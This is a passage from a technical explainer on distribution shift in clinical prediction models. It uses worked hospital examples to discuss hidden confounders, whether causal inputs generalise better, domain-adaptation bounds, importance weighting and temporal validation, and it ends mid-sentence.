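If that factor is the resistant strain, the share of carriers varied with a standard deviation of 0.045/0.6, or 7.5 percentage points.

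Over 60 months, a standard deviation above about 0.025 would be significant at the 5% level. A shared factor that contributes only 0.012 would push the standard deviation past this threshold about half the time, so the hospital would often miss a strain whose share varied by two points from month to month.

Some hidden variables cannot be detected from the recorded data. If each patient independently has a 10% chance of carrying the strain in every month, then each has a 26% chance of deteriorating, and the monthly rate varies by 0.022, just as it would if the strain did not exist. The same is true if exactly the same share of patients carried it throughout. Rates that vary no more than chance predicts are therefore evidence against a hidden factor that fluctuated, but not against one that was constant for five years and is about to change, which is how the example began.

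Small outbreaks can also produce overdispersion. If patients came in groups of five with the same outcome, the monthly rate would have a standard deviation of 0.049 without any factor that lasted the whole month. The hospital can distinguish these explanations by calculating a rate for each half of every month. If a factor lasts all month and contributes a standard deviation of 0.045, the two halves will have a correlation of about 0.68. If small groups are the cause and each falls within one half, the correlation will be close to zero.

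In practice, patients will have many different readings, so the hospital can add up the model's predicted risks p for each month and compare the total with the number of patients who deteriorated. If the predictions are right and the patients are independent, the variance of that number is the sum of p(1 − p). This comparison will not flag the flu season if the model already includes the month as an input.

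The hospital can repeat the check with wards, laboratories or admitting doctors in place of months. A factor that never changed over time may still differ between wards, so comparing them gives some idea of what would happen if it did change. The check's only source of information is the differences between groups of cases, which are a nuisance when fitting one model to all the cases. Reddy and Balasubramanian, in *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts*, likewise use data that are not i.i.d. to detect and measure hidden confounding.

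When an outcome can take more than two values, a model's prediction errors can also hint at an unrecorded variable. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023) finds that the moments of the errors, such as their variance, can show how strongly the outcome depends on an unobserved cause. Suppose a model predicts length of stay, and its errors have a standard deviation of one day for younger patients and three for older ones. If the same hidden variable causes the errors in both groups, its effect is about three times as large for older patients. Ordinary noise could produce the same pattern, so the inference needs assumptions about the noise. The method also fails for a yes-or-no outcome like deterioration, because the variance of the outcome among patients with the same inputs depends only on their average risk, whatever the hidden variable does.

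### Confounder drift

The resistant strain was independent of the recorded inputs, but a hidden confounder affects both those inputs and the outcome. Barboza and colleagues call a change in a confounder's distribution *confounder drift*. One can assign numbers to their example of a treatment and an unrecorded severity.

Suppose a treatment raises every patient's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 40% to 50% in severe ones. Doctors treat 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones. Later, severe cases rise from 20% of all patients to 50%.

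| | 20% severe | 50% severe |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery among treated patients | 70% | 58% |
| Recovery among untreated patients | 78% | 72% |
| Recovery if doctors treated everyone | 82% | 70% |
| Recovery if doctors treated nobody | 72% | 60% |

In both periods treated patients do worse than untreated ones, although the treatment helps everyone. A model given only treatment status will learn the rates in the first two rows, which both fall when severe cases become more common. Barboza and colleagues prove more generally that confounder drift can change P(Y|X) while the effect of X on patients with a given value of the confounder stays the same. They add that the average result of treating everyone also changes, as in the third row.

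When nobody records the confounder, observational data alone cannot show that the mechanism stayed the same. Recovery could also have fallen because the disease became more dangerous while the mix of cases stayed the same. The same problem arises with the resistant strain. The risk would be 0.56 if 60% of patients carried the strain, but also if carriers remained at 10% and the risks rose to 0.92 for them and 0.52 for everyone else.

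Experiments can provide evidence that the records lack. A randomised trial in each period would show that the treatment still raises recovery by 10 points, which would rule out the explanation that it had stopped working. Barboza and colleagues also simulated several kinds of drift and found that these left different patterns in the data. However, anyone who builds a simulation knows its causal structure, whereas a hospital usually does not know the causal structure behind its own data.

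### The case for using only causes

Many researchers conclude from this causal account that a model that uses only the direct causes of Y should work anywhere, whereas one that uses symptoms or other correlates may fail. They reason that if new circumstances change the inputs but not the process that turns causes into outcomes, then P(Y | all direct causes of Y) stays the same.

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the theorem behind this advice. Suppose the data include every direct cause of the outcome, and the target distribution differs from the source only because something has changed the inputs, by any amount. Then the model that uses the direct causes has the lowest possible worst-case error. A model that relies on any other input has a larger worst-case error, because that input could change without limit.

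The theorem is about the worst case, which may never occur. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the tradeoff with skin cancer. A model trained in one population could use only the causes of the disease, or the causes and a symptom. Leaving the symptom out makes the model less accurate for no benefit if the symptom looks the same in a population with a different skin tone, but including it may make the model's predictions worse if it looks different there. Kostin and colleagues point out that data from the source distribution, however plentiful, cannot show which inputs will keep the same relation to the outcome, so choosing the inputs requires knowledge of causes and of what has changed.

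### Tests on sixteen datasets

Nastl and Hardt tested the advice on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task they trained models on some groups and tested them on others, such as people from another region or with another type of insurance. They sorted the inputs by their likely relation to the outcome. For a diabetes diagnosis, for example, they classed sex, education, marital status and former smoking as *causal*. They classed obesity and diet as only *arguably causal*, because a diagnosis can also change how people eat. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as *anti-causal*, since diabetes raises the risk of both.

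Models with all the inputs were the most accurate in every task, within the margin of error, both on the groups they were trained on and on new ones. In all five tasks with anti-causal inputs, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy on the new groups. Methods designed to find stable causal relations did no better than ordinary models with the arguably causal inputs. Algorithms for discovering causes rarely found any, and one classified working few weeks in the past year as a cause of unemployment. Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, plus another 468,000 to check whether misclassifying an input would have changed the result.

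The causal models lost partly because they had far less information, which has little to do with stability. In the two intensive care tasks, they used 5 of 7,491 inputs. In 7 of the 16 tasks, they did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

A fairer test of stability is the *shift gap*, the change in accuracy between the old groups and the new ones. If causal relations persist better than others, causal models should lose less accuracy, even if they start with less. Instead, models with all the inputs lost significantly less in seven tasks, and the causal models did better in only one, predicting hospital deaths, where they predicted the majority outcome. But a model that always predicts the more common outcome loses exactly as much accuracy as that outcome loses in frequency, so its shift gap is not evidence about any relation between inputs and outcome. The arguably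 causal inputs make a better comparison, since they usually carry enough information to predict well. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models using them had a shift gap indistinguishable from that of models using all the inputs.

Most of the tasks come from a benchmark that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt assembled in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). They compared 19 kinds of model on 15 tasks, and found that accuracy on the old groups and the change in how common the outcome was together explained 99% of the variance in accuracy on the new groups. This suggests that more inputs helped because, on these datasets, whatever made a model more accurate on the old groups usually made it more accurate on the new ones too. Nastl and Hardt similarly suggest that the groups contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions. That would be covariate shift, so the best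 predictor for one group would also be the best for the others.

The shifts in these tasks are between regions, insurance types or levels of education, and seldom between years. The tasks are a reasonable guide to whether a model would work at a neighbouring hospital, but they include no change like a new record system or a policy of testing everyone at night.

### Were the causal inputs stable?

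In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that Nastl and Hardt's results don't test the theory, because its assumptions did not hold. On three of the datasets where models using all inputs had the largest advantage, many inputs that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most. When predicting income, these included place of birth and race. For many of the non-causal inputs, that relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues infer that either Nastl and Hardt misclassified some inputs or hidden confounders were present.

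They also simulated a case in which the causal model wins. The outcome is

y = a × x + s × (b · r) + noise

where x is the causal input, r stands for the other inputs, and s is 1 in the training data. When s stayed at 1, the model with all inputs was better. When s changed to −1, the model with x alone was better.

To see how large the change has to be, suppose there is a single other input r, independent of x, and that a, b and all the variances are 1. On the new data, the model with both inputs has a mean squared error of 1 + (1 − s)², and the model with x alone has 1 + s². These are equal at s = 0.5, so the relation between r and the outcome has to lose more than half its strength before dropping r reduces the error. At s = −1 the errors are 5 and 2. Nastl and Hardt also found in simulations that causal inputs predict better only after a strong shift.

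The simulation shows only that stable inputs are better than unstable ones, which nobody disputes. It doesn't show that *causal* inputs are safer, because its equation generates y from r as well as from x, so one could equally call r a cause whose effect reversed. The reply also risks being circular. If researchers count an input as causal only when its relation to the outcome is stable, no dataset could ever show that causal relations are unstable.

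Nastl and Hardt think that causal relations are often local. They cite studies in which smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but much less in California. The one clear exception among their own datasets supports this view. The task was to predict whether a pupil would answer a question correctly, and models did better at new schools when they were not given the skill the question tested, even though that skill surely affects the answer. A possible explanation is that schools differ in which skills they teach well, so a question on rounding might be easy at one school and hard at another. Teaching quality would then be a hidden variable.

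### Hidden confounding as an explanation

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, make hidden variables the general explanation. They argue that real datasets nearly always lack some variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome, and that its distribution differs between places. The relation between causes and outcome is then unstable too, and other inputs can help by carrying information about what is missing. In predicting who receives food stamps, for example, a state's economic policies might affect both household income and eligibility. (This suggestion came from GPT-4o, which they asked for possible confounders.)

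They trained five kinds of model on datasets from the TableShift benchmark, using Nastl and Hardt's classification of the inputs. The table shows average accuracy on new groups.

| Method | Causal inputs | Causal and arguably causal | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (trains for the worst group) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
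| IRM (seeks stable relations) | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREX (seeks equal errors across groups) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Adding the arguably causal inputs helped every method, by up to 7 percentage points. Adding the rest helped only two of the five, and for XGBoost the gain was 0.3 points. The evidence against a *strict* causal selection is therefore much stronger than the evidence for including everything. The poor results of the last two methods are harder to interpret. Each figure is an average over five random choices of settings, which puts methods that need careful tuning at a disadvantage. The averages may also depend on the choice of datasets. In slides for the published version of *When Shifts Happen*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues list an accuracy on new groups of 80.9% for a neural network, compared with 73.3% in the preprint, but the comparison between sets of inputs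 is the same.

This table would look much the same if the extra inputs were merely informative, so it doesn't show that hidden confounding is the reason. Reddy and colleagues argue more directly that P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) all differ between groups in all eight datasets. Hidden confounding would cause that, but so would a change in the mechanism itself, as with severity and treatment. Their figures for the change in P(Y|X) are also too large to be correct. Reddy and colleagues measure this change as the number of bits of information the group provides about the outcome, given the inputs. A yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit, but they report between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of the eight datasets.

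Another of their theorems, about a hidden variable U that affects both inputs and outcome, also has a problem. It implies that a prediction can be only as informative as the inputs are within each group of cases with the same U, and they conclude that a model should learn a separate relation for each group. Suppose two hospitals have equally many patients, and U is 0 for everyone at the first and 1 for everyone at the second. An input X is 1 for 10% of patients at the first hospital and 90% at the second. The risk of the outcome is 10%, plus 40 percentage points if X is 1 and another 40 if U is 1. Within each hospital, X provides about 0.06 bits of information about the outcome. Across both hospitals it provides 0.42 bits, because X also indicates which hospital a patient is in. The theorem requires these two figures to be equal, so it can't hold in general.

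The advice may still be good, and a simulation by Reddy and colleagues shows how it can work. They generated data in which Y rises with X inside every group, but a hidden confounder makes Y fall with X in the pooled data. A regression on X alone got the direction of the relationship wrong, and so did the methods designed to generalise. When they gave the regression summary statistics for each group, such as the mean of X, it got the direction right. Adding a *proxy*, a recorded variable that depends on the hidden confounder, reduced the error further.

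### A proxy for the resistant strain

The hospital could use both ideas. Suppose it records whether a patient came from a nursing home, as 80% of carriers and 10% of other patients did. Coming from a nursing home does not itself affect the risk. In the original five years, 17% of patients with X = 1 came from nursing homes, and a model with this input learns a risk of 0.48 for them and 0.21 for the others.

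When the share of carriers grows to 60%, 52% of patients come from nursing homes, so the proxy makes the shift visible on admission, before anyone deteriorates. But it corrects only part of the error. The model's average prediction rises from 0.26 to 0.35, while the true average is 0.56. Patients from nursing homes are now much more likely to be carriers, and the true risk in that group is 0.75.

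The hospital can do better if it also gives the model each month's *share* of patients from nursing homes. In this example, the monthly risk rises by 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 for every unit of that share, and the hospital could estimate this slope from the same monthly variation that caused the overdispersion. For a month with a share of 52%, it would predict

0.26 + 0.86 × (0.52 − 0.17) ≈ 0.56

which is correct. If the number of carriers had never varied, the hospital would have had no way to estimate the slope.

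This prediction also assumes that the relation is still linear at a share of 52% and that the share is still a reliable proxy. The monthly share had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points in the past, so 52% is far outside anything in the records. The proxy would fail if a new nursing home opened nearby and its residents were no more likely than other people to carry the strain. The share would then rise, and the model would predict an outbreak that wasn't happening.

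The conference version of *When Shift Happens* recommends "non-causal but informative covariates", a broader category than the proxies discussed in the preprint. The difference matters to a hospital because an input can be informative about the outcome without tracking the hidden variable that is going to change, and such an input offers no protection against the change.

### Choosing the inputs

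Drawing blood at 3 a.m. doesn't make a patient deteriorate, so a strict causal selection would omit the time of the test. Reddy and colleagues would keep it as a proxy for the doctors' worry, which the hospital doesn't record. Keeping it would be the better choice until the hospital started testing everyone at night.

The hospital's best reason for dropping an input is a specific expectation that its relation to the outcome will change a lot. Nastl and Hardt name two tasks with such a change in which they think causal methods might do better. One is predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, where patients don't receive the care that shaped the hospital's records. The other is predicting deaths in intensive care across a change of record system, like the one at the Boston hospital in 2008. If the staff expect only moderate changes, or know that important causes are missing from the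 data, the evidence favours keeping most of the inputs. Regimes are also hidden variables, so an input that differs between them can help in the same way as the nursing-home column.

The hospital can leave part of the choice until later if it can wait for some outcomes from the new distribution. Kostin and colleagues study this situation for linear models. The hospital first trains several candidates on its old records, each with a different set of inputs that might be stable, and then uses n new cases to choose or combine them. If one of m candidates is nearly right for the new distribution, this step adds an excess error of roughly ln(m)/n, whereas training a new model with d inputs on the new cases alone gives an excess error of about d/n. With 1,000 new cases and 50 inputs, the excess error is 0.05 for retraining and 0.0007 for choosing between two candidates, ignoring constants.

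This advantage comes from knowing which candidates to consider. A hospital with no causal knowledge would have to include every possible set of inputs. For 50 inputs that is 2⁵⁰ candidates, and the added error rises to 0.035, not much better than retraining. The candidates' errors on the new distribution also have to differ by at least about ln(m)/n. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can reliably pick the better of two candidates when the difference is smaller. In their linear models, large shifts do the most damage but also produce large differences between candidates, so causal knowledge is most useful after large shifts.

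## What can be guaranteed when the new distribution differs

Until next year's first outcomes arrive, the hospital has complete records from the source distribution but at most the inputs from the target distribution. Learning theorists call cases without outcomes *unlabelled*. Several theorems give upper bounds on a model's error on such cases, but each depends on an assumption that the hospital cannot confirm from its data.

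### A dose that nobody has received

Suppose doctors have only ever prescribed a drug at 10 mg or 20 mg, and in five years of records, nobody on 10 mg deteriorated and everybody on 20 mg did. Next year every patient on the drug will take a new 15 mg tablet. If the drug becomes dangerous at 12 mg, all of them will deteriorate, and if it becomes dangerous at 18 mg, none will. The records and the list of next year's patients and doses are the same in either case, so we can't tell from them which will happen.

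A model that predicts deterioration for a share q of the new patients is wrong for a share 1 − q in the first case and q in the second. The two error rates add up to 1, so one of them is at least 50%, and no model is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. More records at 10 mg and 20 mg would not help, because the hospital needs information about the drug that is not in its records. The change in patients is also a covariate shift, since the doses have changed but the risk at any given dose has not.

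### The adaptation bound

A guarantee therefore needs an assumption that connects the two distributions. The best-known one comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues, and Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, set it out along with many later variants. For yes-or-no predictions it is

target error ≤ source error + D + λ

Both D and λ depend on the class of models the hospital is willing to consider. Any two models in the class disagree at some rate on source cases and at some rate on target cases. The divergence D is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. λ, the error of the best joint model, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the class achieves.

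The proof takes three steps. Let h be the hospital's model and h* the best joint model.

1. If h is wrong about a target case, then either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate of disagreement on target cases.
2. By the definition of D, the rate of disagreement on target cases is at most D above the rate on source cases.
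3. When the models disagree on a source case, one of them is wrong. The rate of disagreement on source cases is therefore at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ. If the source error is 0.05, D is 0.10 and λ is 0.02, the target error is at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.17.

The hospital can estimate D from inputs alone by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. If the best classifier of the permitted form is right 55% of the time on an even mixture, D is 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. A more flexible class of models makes D larger, because it contains more ways to tell the two groups apart.

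The estimate also needs a margin for sampling error, which the 0.17 does not include. For the earlier rules with a single heart-rate cutoff, 10,000 unlabelled cases from each distribution give a margin of 0.19 at 95% confidence, which is larger than the rest of the bound. A million cases from each would reduce the margin to 0.02.

Even with unlimited data, the bound can be far above the true error. When the nursing home opened, the model's error rose from 8% to 10%. The share of patients aged 80 or over rose by 20 percentage points, so if two models in the class disagree about exactly those patients, D is at least 0.20. The bound is then at least 28% before adding λ.

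### Why nobody can measure λ from inputs

Suppose every target outcome in the numerical example were reversed. The source records and the target inputs would not change, so the source error would still be 0.05 and D would still be 0.10. But λ would rise from 0.02 to at least 0.88. In the original example, no model's target error exceeds its source error by more than 0.12. Reversing the outcomes turns a target error of e into 1 − e, so any model's source error and new target error add up to at least 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. The bound would then exceed 1 and guarantee nothing.

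Redko and colleagues conclude that quantifying λ usually takes at least some labelled target cases. But a hospital with those labels could measure its model's target error directly. With 1,000 labelled cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points, much tighter than the adaptation bound. The adaptation bound is therefore more useful for working out what must be true for an old model to work than for calculating an error rate.

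For hospitals with some target labels, a version of the bound can also be used to estimate when old records stop being worth using. Ignoring them minimises the bound once the number of labelled target cases exceeds roughly the VC dimension divided by (D + λ)². For a VC dimension of 50 and the figures above, that is 50/0.12², or about 3,500 cases. The threshold that minimises the error may be different.

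### Which assumptions are enough

Researchers who adapt models to new distributions commonly assume covariate shift, a small divergence between the old and new distributions, or a small λ. Ben-David and colleagues asked which pairs of these assumptions are enough for adaptation when the target cases have no labels.

| Assumptions | Enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift and small λ | No | The 15 mg dose |
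| Covariate shift and small divergence | No | The heart monitors below |
| Small divergence and small λ | Yes | The adaptation bound |

For each of the two pairs that fail, they proved that no method works, however many cases it has. Some pair of distributions satisfies both assumptions, yet any method has at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more for some way of assigning the outcomes. (One sentence in the survey names small divergence and small λ as a pair that fails. This must be a slip, since the survey's own bound shows that they suffice.)

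The 15 mg dose illustrates the first row. A single threshold, either 12 mg or 18 mg, classifies every patient correctly in both years, so λ is 0, but we can't tell from the records which of the two it is.

An example in the survey, adapted here to heart monitors, illustrates the second. The old monitors display only odd heart rates, from 41 to 139, and the new ones display only even rates, from 42 to 140. Patients are spread evenly over the possible readings. No patient on the old monitors deteriorated, and every patient on the new ones will. Any range of heart rates contains almost the same share of old and new patients, so D is 0.02 for the heart-rate rules. The best rule on the old records flags nobody, so it is wrong about every new patient. No rule does well on both groups, and λ is 0.98. The adaptation bound gives 0 + 0.02 + 0.98 = 1, which equals the target error here.

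The monitors satisfy the covariate shift assumption only because no heart rate occurs in both groups, so none can have a different risk in each. The assumption therefore can't be used to predict risk in the new group from the old one. Real records have a milder form of this problem. With dozens of columns, hardly any new patient matches an old one exactly, and assuming that P(Y|X) is unchanged lets us infer little about a patient whose X has never occurred.

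Assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes is a much weaker remedy than it sounds when there are many inputs. Ben-David and Ruth Urner studied an otherwise very favourable case. All target patients have the same outcome, so one labelled target case would reveal it. The divergence is zero for the two rules that predict this outcome or its opposite for everyone, and every kind of target case is at least half as common in the source as in the target. Suppose each input runs from 0 to 1 and patients with different outcomes are always at least 0.1 apart. To guarantee an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, any method without target labels needs at least 135,000 cases if there are 10 inputs, and about 22 billion if there are 20.

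### Aligning representations

Since the bound contains D, many researchers have tried to reduce D by training a neural network to transform the inputs so that source and target cases look alike. They then train a model on the transformed source cases and hope it works on the target. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that this can fail completely.

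Their example can be restated in terms of blood sugar. The source patients all have low blood sugar, and the half with the lowest readings deteriorate. The target patients all have high blood sugar, and the half with the highest readings deteriorate. A rule that flags anyone too far from the normal range is right about everybody. Rescaling each group's readings to run from 0 to 1 makes the two groups indistinguishable and reduces D to zero, but a score of 0.1 then indicates danger in the source and safety in the target. Whatever a model predicts for a given score, it is right in one group and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 1. A model that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target patient. Alignment removes the divergence but raises λ from 0 to 1.

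Zhao and colleagues also prove that some loss is unavoidable whenever the outcome is more common in one group than in the other. A simple version of the argument applies to the virus that doubled the deterioration rate from 5% to 10%. If the transformed inputs have the same distribution in both periods, any model flags the same share of patients in both. Its error rate in each period is at least the difference between the share it flags and the share who deteriorate. A model that flags 5% is therefore wrong about at least 5% of patients during the outbreak, and whatever share a model flags, its error rates for the two periods add up to at least 5 percentage points.

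### Importance weighting

If the hospital is willing to assume covariate shift, and the source contains every kind of target case, it can correct for the shift without transforming the inputs. It gives each source case the weight

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

Each source case is weighted by its target probability divided by its source probability. Multiplying a case's source probability by this weight gives its target probability, so the weighted average of the errors on source cases equals the average error on the target.

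When the nursing home opened, patients aged 80 or over went from 20% to 40% of admissions. Each older patient therefore gets a weight of 40/20 = 2, and each younger patient gets 60/80 = 0.75. Among the 10,000 held-out admissions, the model was wrong about 320 older patients and 480 younger ones. The weighted error rate is (320 × 2 + 480 × 0.75)/10,000 = 10%, which is the true error rate after the change. The hospital can calculate it without any new outcomes. With many inputs, the hospital can get the weights from a classifier that separates source from target cases. If source and target cases are mixed evenly and the classifier gives a case an 80% chance of being from the target, that case's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

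Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the average. Let p be a group's share of the source and q its share of the target. Then n weighted cases are about as informative as

n / Σ (q²/p)

unweighted ones, where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose a neighbouring hospital closes and transferred patients rise from 2% to 50% of admissions. The sum is 0.5²/0.02 + 0.5²/0.98 ≈ 12.8, so 10,000 records are worth about 780. Hoeffding's margin grows from 1.4 to 4.9 percentage points. The reason is that half of the estimate now depends on 200 transferred patients, each with a weight of 25. For the nursing home, 10,000 records are still worth 8,000. A group that is missing from the source has p = 0, which leaves no information at all, as with the 15 mg dose.

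The hospital can also use the weights when it trains a model. Redko and colleagues describe an example with one input x, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The outcome is 0 when x is between 0.7 and 0.9, say, and 1 everywhere else, and the model can only predict 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it. On the source, the best cutoff is 0.7, which gets only the top tenth wrong. If all the target cases are in that top tenth, the model is wrong about every one of them. Training on weighted cases moves the cutoff to 1 and removes the error on the target. The weights help because the model is too simple to fit the whole range. A model flexible enough to learn P(Y|X) everywhere would not need them.

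Weights can correct for a label shift too, but then they depend on the outcome. In the simplified model with two scores, 20% of patients had the high score, including 68% of those who deteriorated and 17.5% of the others. Suppose 22.5% of new patients have it. If P(X|Y) is unchanged, the new deterioration rate π satisfies

0.68π + 0.175(1 − π) = 0.225

so π is about 10%. If instead P(Y|X) is unchanged, the risks are still 17% and 2%, and the rate is 0.225 × 17% + 0.775 × 2% ≈ 5.4%. The hospital sees the same inputs in both cases, and the two assumptions lead to estimates that differ by a factor of almost two.

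### A learner that may refuse

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, propose letting the learner decline to produce a model. It receives labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases, and either refuses or accepts and returns a model. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, the model's target error is at most ε.
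- **Completeness:** if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

A learner that always refused would be sound, so the definition also needs completeness to be useful. When the inputs have changed, the learner may accept or refuse, as long as it accepts a bad model with probability at most δ. Neither soundness nor completeness requires any assumption about the target inputs.

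The drug example shows how such a learner can work. Suppose the hospital knows that the drug becomes dangerous at a single threshold dose. Its records show that the threshold is between 10 mg and 20 mg, and all thresholds in that range give the same predictions for anyone outside it. The hospital only has to count the target patients whose doses are in that range. If they make up 1% of target patients, any threshold in the range is wrong about at most 1%, and the hospital can accept. If everyone takes 15 mg, it should refuse. It can still accept if the share of patients on 20 mg doubles, since that doesn't change which predictions are right.

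Klivans and colleagues apply this idea to halfspaces, which are rules that flag a patient when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a cutoff. Another of their methods compares moments, which are the averages of each input, each square, each product of two inputs, and so on up to some degree. The learner returns no rule if any source and target moments differ too much, and otherwise fits a polynomial of that degree. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so when enough moments match, two polynomials that are close on the source are also close on the target. For 50 inputs and moments up to degree 4, the learner must compare more than 300,000 averages.

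These tests still need much less time or data than the alternatives. All known algorithms for computing the divergence take exponential time even for halfspaces, and testing whether two distributions are close can require a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But the efficient tests rely on strong assumptions about the *source* inputs, such as that they are normally distributed, which hospital records are not. Some classes of rules still take a long time to learn. Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner that meets both conditions needs exponential time for monotone rules, under which raising an input never turns a positive prediction into a negative one.

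Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extend the method to neural networks that predict a number, such as length of stay. If their learner accepts, the target error is at most

best source error + λ + ε

where error means the square root of the average squared error. Suppose that the best network has an error of one day on both distributions, and no network does better on either. Then λ is 1 + 1 = 2, and the guarantee is an error of just over three days, even though nothing has gone wrong.

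The source inputs no longer have to be normally distributed, but extreme values must be sufficiently rare. The target outcomes must also be limited, because a few enormous ones could make the squared error arbitrarily large without being detectable from the inputs. The running time is polynomial for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units if the source inputs are bounded. For a broader class of networks, the exponent in the time bound doubles with each added layer, so the result is far from covering the large networks now in use.

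### Why concept shift passes the test

If the early-antibiotics policy changes P(Y|X) next year but the input distribution stays the same, the test will accept with high probability, even if every outcome is reversed. This is because the test compares only inputs, and completeness requires it to accept with high probability when their distribution is unchanged.

Soundness holds only because the definition excludes concept shift. In the basic version, a single rule produces the outcomes in both distributions. In a more general version, the rules may differ, but the learner then guarantees only that the target error is at most a constant times λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this dependence on λ.

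In the previous section's example of the unrecorded resistant strain, a model that predicts no deterioration for any patient with X = 1 is wrong 26% of the time in the source and 56% of the time in the target. No other prediction has a lower sum of the two error rates, so λ for these patients is 0.82. It would be 0.52 if the strain had not spread. The general version's guarantee still holds, but it is almost uninformative at such values of λ, and the hospital cannot see that λ has changed.

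### Which processes permit learning at all

The theorems so far compare one source distribution with one target distribution. Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, drops fixed distributions and asks which processes for generating inputs permit learning. He assumes that a fixed, unknown function f* determines the outcome for every input without noise, which excludes concept shift. A process permits learning if some method's long-run average error shrinks to zero as the amount of training data grows, whatever f* is.

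For a model trained once on the first n cases, the exact condition is that the long-run share of cases in categories absent from those n cases shrinks to zero as n grows. This must hold for every way of dividing the possible inputs into a finite or infinite list of categories.

Every stationary process meets this condition, but so do many others. Suppose two kinds of patient alternate in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 cases and so on. The cumulative share of each kind keeps moving between about one third and two thirds, so the process is not stationary. Even so, data that include both kinds give a learner all the information it needs.

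Hanneke also gives a process that fails the condition. The first case has one input value, the next two cases share a second, the next four share a third, and the run length keeps doubling with each new value. A model trained on any finite part of this sequence has no data on the values that make up almost all of the future. But a learner that receives each outcome after predicting it can be wrong only the first time a value appears. It makes at most 20 errors in the first million cases, because they contain only 20 values.

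Seeing new inputs without their outcomes still helps, though less than this. A learner that keeps updating on unlabelled cases can learn from exactly the same processes as a model trained once, but a single updating method works for all of them. Hanneke proves that no single method for training a model once can do so when the inputs are, for example, real numbers.

No test can determine whether a process permits learning if infinitely many inputs are possible. To prove this, Hanneke gives any proposed test the same input repeatedly. Learning would be possible if this continued forever, so the test must eventually answer yes with probability above one half. He then gives it a previously unused input each time, which would make learning impossible if it continued forever, until the test is more likely to answer no. He keeps alternating between the two patterns in this way. Either the test eventually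 stops changing its answer, in which case the current pattern continues forever and the test is wrong about it, or it never settles on an answer. Ryabko argues in the same way that no test can tell whether two stationary sequences share a distribution.

The only exception is when the set of possible inputs is finite. Learning is then possible under every process, and the test can always return yes. The set of possible hospital records is technically finite, because each column holds a limited number of digits. But 50 yes-or-no columns allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, and at 20,000 admissions a year the hospital would need 56 billion years to see them all once.

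## Estimating performance in use before release

The guarantees in the previous section depend on assumptions that the hospital cannot confirm. Before it switches the model on next month, it can also measure how well the model performs on cases that resemble future use. There are several ways to do this, but each holds fixed some things that may change after release, and can't detect errors caused by those changes.

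| Check | What it holds fixed | What it lets vary |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out set | Hospital, period, recording practices, staff who see no scores | The individual patients |
| Later period | Hospital, staff who see no scores | Patients, treatments, recording practices |
| Another site | Staff who see no scores | Everything about the hospital, and often the period |
| Silent trial | Hospital, staff who see no scores | Patients, treatments, the live data feed |
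| Simulated deployment | The users' messages, which come from an earlier model's traffic | The model |

The hospital's error rate of 8% comes from a random held-out set. Those 10,000 admissions span the same five years as the training data, so any change during that time affects both alike. In *temporal validation*, the hospital would instead train on the first four years and test on the fifth. The fifth year's 20,000 admissions give a Hoeffding margin of 1.0 percentage point. The hospital can also test on the second, third and fourth years, each time using a model trained only on the years before. The four results together give a rough idea of how much difference a year makes. But the hospital will probably want to release a model trained on all five years, and that model can't be tested this way until the sixth year.

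### Thirst after surgery

Zhan, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, describe a model that passed a test on randomly held-out patients but failed one on later patients. The model used six predictors, including the length of the operation, blood loss and use of the drug esmolol, to predict which patients at a hospital in Nanjing would be thirsty when they woke from surgery. Patients rated their thirst from 0 to 10 within half an hour of reaching the recovery unit, and a rating of 4 or more counted as moderate-to-severe thirst. Zhan and colleagues randomly split 928 patients from January 2023 to March 2024 into 650 for training and 278 for testing. They then applied the model, unchanged, to 152 patients from April to August 2024.

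They measured calibration by fitting the equation

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × predicted log-odds

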